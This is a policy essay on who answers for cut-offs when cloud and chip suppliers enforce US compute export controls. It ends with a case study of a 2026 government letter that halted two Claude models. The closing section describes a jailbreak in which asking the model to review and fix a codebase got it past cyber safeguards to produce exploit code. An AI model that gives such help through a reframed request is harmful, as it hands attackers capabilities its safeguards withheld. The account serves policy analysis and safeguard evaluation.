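# Public-law accountability for privately enforced compute restrictions

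## How private companies come to enforce compute restrictions

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments, above all that of the United States, increasingly restrict who may have it. They leave much of the enforcement to suppliers, meaning the cloud providers, data-centre operators and chipmakers that sell or rent compute. Suppliers screen their customers, report some of them to the authorities and turn others away. A supplier that does this because the law requires it or officials ask for it is a private enforcer. A cut-off occurs when a supplier refuses, suspends or ends a customer's access to compute.

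Public law, the rules that bind governments in their dealings with everyone else, mostly assumes that an official makes the decision. If a tax office wrongly freezes a bank account, the owner knows whom to challenge and roughly how. It is much less clear who has to justify the decision, and to whom, when a cloud company suspends an account because of a regulation or a phone call from a government department.

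### Why governments act through suppliers

Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but not a chip. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training an advanced system takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Whoever controls the hardware can keep a particular user from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure what they do. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or house them in large numbers.

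Few companies own the data centres used to train large AI models because each one needs land, power, cooling and fast connections, all paid for up front, and training a large model has required chips that sit close together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that this favours companies that build on a huge scale and leads most AI developers to rent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all of their compute from the big owners and other cloud companies. Ownership is only a rough guide to which companies can cut off a developer's access, since Meta is not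 a major cloud company, but it does show how few companies control most of the supply.

A government that wants to reach AI developers can therefore go to a handful of companies that already know their customers and bill them by the hour. Suppliers also have more control over compute they rent out than over chips they sell. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a supplier can see how much compute each customer is using and shut off access at any stage, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export or control what its new owner does with it. They proposed that the US government require suppliers to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do.

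Banks have for years enforced restrictions on their customers by verifying identities and trying to stop illicit payments, much as airlines check passengers and deny boarding to some of them. Heim and colleagues cite both as precedents, and add that far fewer companies can supply compute for the most advanced AI than can offer bank accounts. Having fewer enforcers makes oversight easier for a regulator, but it also makes a refusal more serious for the customer. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few other suppliers to try, whereas someone turned away by one bank can try many others.

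### What suppliers can and cannot do

Heim and colleagues divide the work governments might ask of suppliers into four roles. A supplier is a securer when it protects the models and data customers keep on its machines, and a record keeper when it stores information on who used how much compute. It is a verifier when it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they claim to do, and an enforcer when it restricts or removes the access of customers that break the rules.

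Suppliers are better at keeping records than at security. Record-keeping is easy because they already log the hardware each customer requests and the hours it runs, and customers can hardly falsify those figures. Suppliers' security is decent against opportunistic attackers but inadequate against well-resourced state hackers.

The difficulties start with verification. A supplier can use billing and hardware data to estimate how much compute a customer has consumed, and it can probably distinguish large-scale training of a model from running a finished one. But it mostly cannot check the details of what the customer's software is doing, such as whether a developer trained on a particular dataset or ran a particular safety test. That would require access to the customer's code and data, which suppliers normally do not look at. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually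 help by using hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a computing task while keeping the rest secret. It was still unproven for this purpose when they wrote.

Even the feasible checks produce errors. One group of researchers reported that their classifier told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers in this field had mostly produced their test data by running the workloads themselves, which makes the data tidier than real use. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means a report to a regulator.

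Cutting off an account is simple by comparison. Suppliers control the hardware physically and through software, and they already revoke accounts. The paper rates the measure "highly feasible". Blocking one dangerous model without cutting off the rest of the account is not currently possible, again because the supplier would have to look inside the account. Gentler options include slowing a customer's access or reducing the number of chips available to it while someone investigates.

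A supplier can end a customer's access without being able to see what the customer was doing. Restrictions enforced this way are therefore likely to depend more on who the customer is than on what it does. US export rules rely heavily on identity, and several depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company, the one at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. But suppliers' data on identity is weak, because customers can fake much of what they submit, including names, addresses and card details. Heim and colleagues suggest that a supplier may have to go as far as commissioning intelligence reports to find the real owner of a company that is trying to hide it. Such checks will miss some disguised customers and fail some innocent ones.

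### Three routes to a cut-off

A supplier may cut a customer off because of a legal command, meaning a statute, regulation or order that forbids or penalizes serving that customer. It may also act on an informal official request, in which someone in government asks, hints or warns without invoking any power to compel. In American law, informal pressure by officials on a private company to act against someone else is called jawboning. Or the supplier may enforce its own terms, the contract that every customer accepts on signing up. Heim and colleagues foresaw all three sources, describing suppliers that carry out regulators' rulings, act on intelligence from law-enforcement agencies, and police their own terms of service.

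In a hypothetical case, a start-up incorporated in the United States rents 1,000 advanced chips from a US cloud supplier. The start-up's founders own most of it, and an investment fund in Shenzhen holds 6%. The supplier comes to believe, wrongly, that the fund is the start-up's ultimate parent and suspends the account, which stops training. The supplier notifies the start-up in a two-line email that it has suspended access pending a compliance review.

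**The legal command.** Suppose the chips sit in a data centre the supplier runs abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other countries. TPP is the measure of chip capability that US export thresholds use. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of a little under 16,000,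 so 1,000 of them exceed the threshold. The requirement also covers a change of use after the chips have left the United States.

The supplier misreads an ownership record, decides that it now has the "knowledge" in question, and suspends the start-up because the start-up has no licence. The start-up is American, but that makes no difference once the supplier has misidentified its parent. BIS had already taken the same approach to chip exports in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), under which the location of the parent's headquarters counts even if the customer is elsewhere. BIS is answerable here for the rule, but the supplier is answerable for the mistaken finding that it applied.

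This arrangement is very new. Before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had already moved in this direction in January 2026, when it published a rule in the Federal Register requiring applicants for certain chip-export licences to show that the recipient would screen remote users with rigorous know-your-customer checks.

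A government official can get a supplier to cut off a customer by asking informally. Suppose a start-up rents chips in Ohio, so a rule about data centres in third countries gives the supplier no reason to act. An official at the Commerce Department phones the supplier's head of compliance and says that her colleagues believe the start-up is Chinese-owned and that the department would be glad to see it gone. She cites no regulation and puts nothing in writing. The supplier, which has other business before the department, takes her word for it and suspends the account. The official chose the target and ought to have to defend that choice, but the suspension email comes from the supplier, and the start-up may never learn that she called.

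**The supplier's own terms.** The chips are still in Ohio, and nobody in government has taken an interest in them. The supplier's contract lets it suspend any customer it believes is controlled by a company in a country under a US arms embargo. Its lawyers added the clause out of caution, and its screening software makes the same mistake about the Shenzhen fund. Here only the supplier is answerable, and it is answerable as a party to a contract, which is very different from how a government department is answerable.

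Real cases will be harder to classify. A supplier can cite its contract in the email even after a call from an official, and one that is unsure whether a regulation applies can suspend service under its own terms to be safe. The start-up could not tell from the two-line email which of these had happened.

### Five questions about accountability

Accountability for a cut-off depends on who made the decision, under what authority and with what reasons, who can review it, and who can see it. For the start-up, these details differ a good deal from one version to the next.

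| | Legal command | Informal request | Supplier's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | BIS made the rule; the supplier applied it to this customer | The official chose the target; the supplier acted | The supplier |
| Under what authority? | A published regulation | None that the official named | The contract |
| With what reasons? | BIS published its reasons for the rule; the supplier kept its finding about the parent to itself | Whatever the official said on the telephone | Whatever the contract obliges the supplier to give |
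| Subject to whose review? | Courts, within narrow limits, for the rule; at first only the supplier for the finding | A court, if the start-up can prove the call | A court or arbitrator, as a contract dispute |
| Visible to whom? | Everyone can read the rule; only the supplier, and perhaps BIS, can see the finding | The official and the supplier | The supplier |

The first question matters most in US law, because the Constitution mainly restrains government. State action is conduct that courts attribute to the government and that is therefore subject to constitutional limits. A company's refusal to do business is ordinarily not state action, but courts have tests for identifying exceptions.

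If the start-up can show state action, it can invoke due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property. Further tests determine how much procedure it is owed and whether rented chips count as property. Judicial review allows a court to examine whether a public body acted within the law and to set aside what it did if not. It is a remedy against BIS or the official who made the decision. If the supplier acted for itself, the start-up can rely only on the ordinary law between private parties.

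Heim and colleagues, who first argued for using compute suppliers to enforce restrictions, wrote that any power to make suppliers halt a training run should come with a process for appeal and corrective action. They also wanted formal rules on when developers may have compute, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and supervision of the suppliers themselves, with spot checks and possibly licences. They worried most about suppliers that develop AI or have close financial ties to a company that does, since these have a motive to collude in false reports. To a start-up that competes with its supplier, the danger that the supplier might cut it off too quickly seems at least as real. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues asked for public consultation before new rules, internal inspectors, public reports and the chance to go to court, because they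 thought control over so much compute would tempt both officials and companies to abuse it.

The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, before the public comment period had ended. Morrison Foerster gives the deadline for comments as January 19, 2027, two months later.

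## Export rules that make suppliers screen their customers

The November 2026 rule controls the export of chips from the United States, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. It does not forbid suppliers to rent chips out, but whether moving a chip needs a licence depends on who will use it remotely. The rule is aimed at companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, above all China.

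This approach regulates cloud computing indirectly because of BIS's own past advice. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. The licence requirement, however, applies to the chips that the supplier must obtain to provide that capacity. Many people doubt that BIS has the power to regulate remote access directly, and this doubt helped a bill granting that power pass the House of Representatives in January 2026, as the law firm Latham & Watkins recounted in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

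BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located". But a chip sale between two US companies inside the United States is ordinarily not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. The control therefore seems not to cover chips that a supplier buys and installs in Ohio, even if a Chinese company rents them.

### What the supplier has to know

The licence requirement is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list, the computers and components in entry 4A090 that contain them, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which 3A090 also lists, is exempt. Morrison Foerster points out that a foreign manufacturer cannot escape the control by building a covered US chip into its own server. The usual exemption from US export rules for foreign goods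 with a small share of US content does not apply here.

Under the regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the company ignored information it had or deliberately avoided finding out, so a supplier cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask who owns a customer.

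BIS's general guidance for exporters adds a list of red flags, signs that something may be wrong with a transaction. For example, a buyer may be reluctant to say what a product is for, or may be in a line of business that has no obvious use for it. An exporter that sees a red flag has to look into it. Otherwise, it can normally take the customer's word, unless a particular rule requires more.

The November rule requires more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the rule and its official explanation, requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has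 its headquarters. The start-up's supplier therefore has to find the Shenzhen fund's 6% stake and then determine that it doesn't affect whether a licence is required.

The hypothetical supplier got the second step wrong. The start-up has no Chinese parent, so the rule probably did not require a suspension. But "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a compliance officer looking at a misleading ownership record could honestly think the definition was met. BIS can settle such a question by telling an individual company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The rule applies even without a letter, and in most cases the supplier will have to decide for itself.

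### Counting to 12,000,000

The control applies only above 12,000,000 units of TPP. A technical note in the control list gives the formula for a single chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the work of training a neural network. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number the chip is working on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this advantage. If a chip scores differently in different modes, the highest score counts, excluding speeds the chip reaches only by skipping zeros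 in the data.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | TPP of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
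| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 | 15.8 million |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 574 | 20.9 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 | 36.0 million |

If the start-up's 1,000 chips are H100s, it is about a third over the threshold. With 750, this control would not have applied, whoever its parent company was. Customers can rent fewer chips before the customer's ownership matters if the chips are newer.

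TPP measures how fast a chip can work, not how long it runs. Under a threshold based on TPP alone, a customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon counts as significant and one that rents 700 for a year does not, although the second does vastly more computing. But a supplier can calculate TPP from its own inventory, without looking at what the customer is running.

Deciding which chips to add together is harder. BIS refers in one place to compute provided to "an entity" with a Chinese or similar parent, and in another to "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre can rent 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies and stay below it. If the threshold applies to all such customers combined, the same data centre exceeds it, at 12.7 million. A supplier that takes the cautious reading has to treat the second company differently because of the first,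 even though the second may not know the first exists.

The count also runs across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the supplier had put 500 of the start-up's H100s in one building and 500 in another, each building would provide 7.9 million, well below the threshold, but if the two were linked the total would again be 15.8 million. Without a provision like this, anyone could avoid the threshold by splitting an order between sites. But large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, and it is unclear how much connection makes them "linked". Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers with Chinese or similar parents from the compute that serves everyone else.

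### Chips already in place

If a foreign data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts to provide compute above the threshold to a covered customer, whoever makes the transfer, including the data centre's owner or operator, needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to keep monitoring customers after they have opened an account. If the Shenzhen fund later bought the whole start-up, for example, the supplier would presumably need a licence to continue providing the same service.

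Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then "face future export restrictions". This is an odd sanction, because it reads more like a warning that the data centre may have trouble buying chips in future than a plain statement that the service becomes unlawful on the ninety-first day. For a company that has to keep replacing its hardware, that may be threat enough. BIS has promised to review applications case by case, but a supplier has to obtain the licence within the 90 days, and filing an application does not obviously protect it if BIS is slow.

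BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. To apply the exception, the supplier has to judge what the customer is doing, which is what suppliers can see least. A recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips, so the supplier will probably have to rely on the customer's word, perhaps backed by a contract. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

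The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if reports are filed, but sources differ on who must file them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exempt companies report monthly. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, or whoever else moves the chips, does the reporting, which fits better with how export licensing generally works.

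BIS has decided which chips and countries the rule covers, where the threshold lies, and who gets a licence. It leaves the supplier to determine who the customer's ultimate parent is, whether two sites are linked, whether a workload is a recommender system, and whether these findings amount to knowledge. BIS's summary of the rule lists duties for data centres, exporters and chip foundries, but no duty to tell a customer that a supplier has classified it as Chinese-owned, and no procedure for the customer to show that the classification is wrong.

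### Chips sold to China, with a list of their users

In January 2026, BIS set more detailed requirements for customer screening in a rule that relaxed controls. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200 and the MI325X. In return, the exporter must make many certifications. Several protect American buyers. For instance, sales to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, measured in TPP. Others concern the chips' end users.

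The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to BIS. The procedures must exclude military and intelligence users, as well as organisations on the Entity List, to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. The exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone not disclosed on the licence unless BIS has authorised it.

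Several companies stand between BIS and the end user. A data centre in China screens its renters, and a chipmaker in California certifies what the data centre has told it about that screening. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless concluded, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, that the policy of selling H200s to China creates ambiguity and enforcement problems. Both are likely when an exporter has to vouch for the conduct of strangers in another country.

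The rule offers remote users no procedure. Nobody has to tell a company that it appears on a list sent to BIS and the other agencies reviewing the application. If its presence on the list contributes to a refusal, the exporter receives the refusal. A company that the data centre rejects during screening has no right under the rule to reasons or reconsideration. Even the independent laboratories that test these chips before export have little protection, since BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason" and may announce the revocation in a letter to an exporter.

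### The parent company's address

The test of where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered predates both 2026 rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it for advanced chips in November 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

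BIS answered in its guidance of May 31, 2026 that it had not. On that reading, the requirement had applied throughout the year in which exporters were unsure of it. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using equipment they already had. The November rule's 90-day deadline is much stricter.

The guidance is about a page long and defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". Most cases are clear without definitions. A wholly owned subsidiary of a Shanghai company has a Chinese parent, and the start-up with its 6% investor does not. The answer is less clear when founders move a company to another country, when a holding company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands has directors who live elsewhere, or when a minority shareholder controls the board. In those cases, the exporter has to decide how BIS's test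 applies. The guidance explains how an exporter can apply for a licence or disclose a past violation, but it includes nothing for a company whose parent an exporter has misidentified.

The rules also vary oddly with where and how a Chinese company gets its chips. If it wants H200s in China, the application gets case-by-case review under the January rule. The same rule kept the presumption of refusal for chips going to the company's own subsidiary in Malaysia. If the company rents the chips from a Malaysian data centre, the data centre's application goes back to case-by-case review under the November rule. BIS may have good reasons for each of these, but a supplier's compliance staff need to know which case applies before they can give a customer a clear answer.

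### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more direct approach. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do, and report when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that someone could use for malicious hacking. The department would have kept for itself the power to order special measures, such as barring suppliers from opening accounts for particular foreign persons or countries.

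This would have divided the work more cleanly, with suppliers establishing identities and an official deciding, in the most serious cases, whom to exclude. It would also have covered US data centres, which the November rule does not seem to cover. But suppliers would still have made many of the refusals, because they would have had to turn away customers whose identity they could not verify.

Companies had until the end of April 2024 to comment, and the Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that the AI training reports were based on. The identification requirement was based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in the last days of his first term and did not revoke. The rule still appears to be only a proposal.

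### Security and vagueness

BIS presents the November rule as a logical extension of the older controls, and its argument here is strong. If a Chinese developer needs the government's permission to buy 1,000 H100s for a building in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the same developer rent 1,000 H100s in the building next door without it. The developer can train a model on rented chips just as it can on chips it owns. BIS believes that models trained this way could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons, steal algorithms and conduct cyber espionage. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-governmental group, has called remote access a "path of least resistance" for those trying to get round the controls on physical chips.

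There is a good case for involving suppliers too, because they have records of who rents what in Johor or Jakarta and BIS does not. A standard based on what the supplier knew or avoided knowing is also harder to evade than a list of forbidden ownership percentages, since a customer that wants to hide its owner will arrange its paperwork to pass any precise test the government publishes. The threshold exempts small customers, and suppliers can seek a license to serve large ones that pose no danger.

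Industry complains mostly that it cannot tell what the rule requires. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies that have to comply, singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as issues to raise with BIS in public comments. It also warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that previously served Chinese customers. BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 gave those operators some reason to think they were within the law. More generally, the firm complains of a lack of clarity since May 2025, when BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule without settling what would replace it.

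Only some of this vagueness has a purpose. If BIS published the exact amount of networking that counts as linking two data centres, operators could stay just below it, and a flexible definition of "knowledge" is justified for the same reason. But knowing whether the 12,000,000 is a total for each customer or for all customers together would not help anyone evade the rule, and a definition of "ultimate parent company" would help honest suppliers at least as much as it would help dishonest customers. BIS could clarify both points in a page of guidance.

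Until it does, a supplier that is unsure about a customer can apply for a licence or drop the customer. Applying takes time and may reveal to BIS that the supplier has been serving the customer without a licence, but it puts the question of whether the customer is Chinese-owned to a government official. If the supplier drops the customer, no official has to consider that question.

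## Confidential government letters and the June 2026 Claude shutdown

Sometimes an official decides whom a company may serve and tells only the company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this by sending an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement. On June 12, 2026, the department sent one to Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. That evening Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models.

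The letter restricted access to models rather than to rented compute. But BIS has sent similar letters to chip companies and could send one to a cloud supplier. That supplier's customers would be in about as weak a position as Anthropic's customers, who had no dealings with the agency and learned of its decision when the service stopped. The case is also unusually well documented, because Bloomberg published the letter, Anthropic gave an account and a customer sued.

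### How an "is informed" letter works

Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations authorises these letters. BIS issues the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most US export controls. Part 744 requires licences for exports that might serve certain dangerous purposes, such as foreign military intelligence, even if the item would not normally need a licence. An exporter usually has to judge whether a sale falls into one of these categories, but when BIS sends a letter, it makes that judgement for the exporter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a confidential written notice to a specific company.

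The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS uses letters to avoid the delay of ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers comments before the rule binds anyone. BIS did not wait for comments on its November rule either, but it did publish that rule.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Those departments do review licence applications, so a company that receives a letter may need more departments to agree to its licence than had to agree to the licence requirement.

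BIS writes to the company that would need the licence. That company's customers don't need one, so the procedure includes no step for telling them, and the government doesn't publish the letters. Recipients can evidently discuss their letters, since several have, but customers must then rely on a company that may prefer to keep quiet. The government has reasons to act quickly and secretly, because a public proposal would give foreign buyers months to stockpile and a detailed explanation could reveal what US intelligence knows about them.

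Chipmakers have the most experience of these letters. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed an immediate licence requirement on exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS published general controls on advanced chips about six weeks later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters about chips and chipmaking equipment often come before broader public restrictions. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed a similar notice about the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the published limits, and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In both cases, Chinese customers could read about the decision in a filing written for Nvidia's shareholders.

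Those notices covered particular chips and particular countries. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

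Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

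Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with compute. As an investor, it stood to lose from a shutdown, so it probably didn't report the jailbreak to harm Anthropic. A supplier with no such stake, or with a competing model to sell, would be harder to trust. Suppliers will often know things about a developer that the government does not, and officials may act on a supplier's report before the developer has a chance to answer it.

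Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not explain what evidence he had. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

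Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and that software can easily disguise their country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

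An American in Ohio thus lost access because of an order that did not apply to her. Lutnick could fairly reply that he had not told Anthropic to cut her off, and Anthropic could fairly reply that it had no other way to comply in time. The order also affected an allied government. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating these two.

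A cloud supplier that received a letter about Chinese-owned customers would be somewhat better placed to identify them, since it has contracts and billing records for its large customers. But it too would have to do so within hours, under threat of prosecution, so it would probably suspend every customer it was unsure of.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to either fix the problem or withdraw the model. He called the danger grave and claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls had been a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

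There is a serious argument for acting before a full investigation. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable is the same underlying model, and Anthropic could offer it to the public only because the safeguards held those abilities back. Anthropic also accepts that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who hears of a working bypass three days after release cannot be sure what else it unlocks. If it unlocks a lot, waiting could allow serious harm.

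According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. By the evening of the letter, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a problem.

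Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, not everything their method might produce. But its claims are specific enough for others to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company within two days. The government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. By Anthropic's account, researchers from that office tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

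Other models could do the same things, and if anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5, removing Fable did little to keep that help from a foreign intelligence service. The R Street Institute objected that Commerce had imposed no similar controls on other developers. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Officials may have had good answers to these objections, but they did not have to include them in the letter.

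### How the models came back

Over the next eighteen days, Commerce and Anthropic negotiated "outside of public view", according to a letter senators sent in August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On June 18, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask Lutnick what evidence he had, what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who in the administration would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

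On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because the government had approved each organisation that could use it. But an organisation missing from the annex had no published criteria to use in arguing for its inclusion.

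Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Fable would be slightly more restrictive when customers regained access.

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1. He based the decision on a new risk evaluation and on promises from Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, coordinate with the government on future releases and disclose malicious use of the two models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations.

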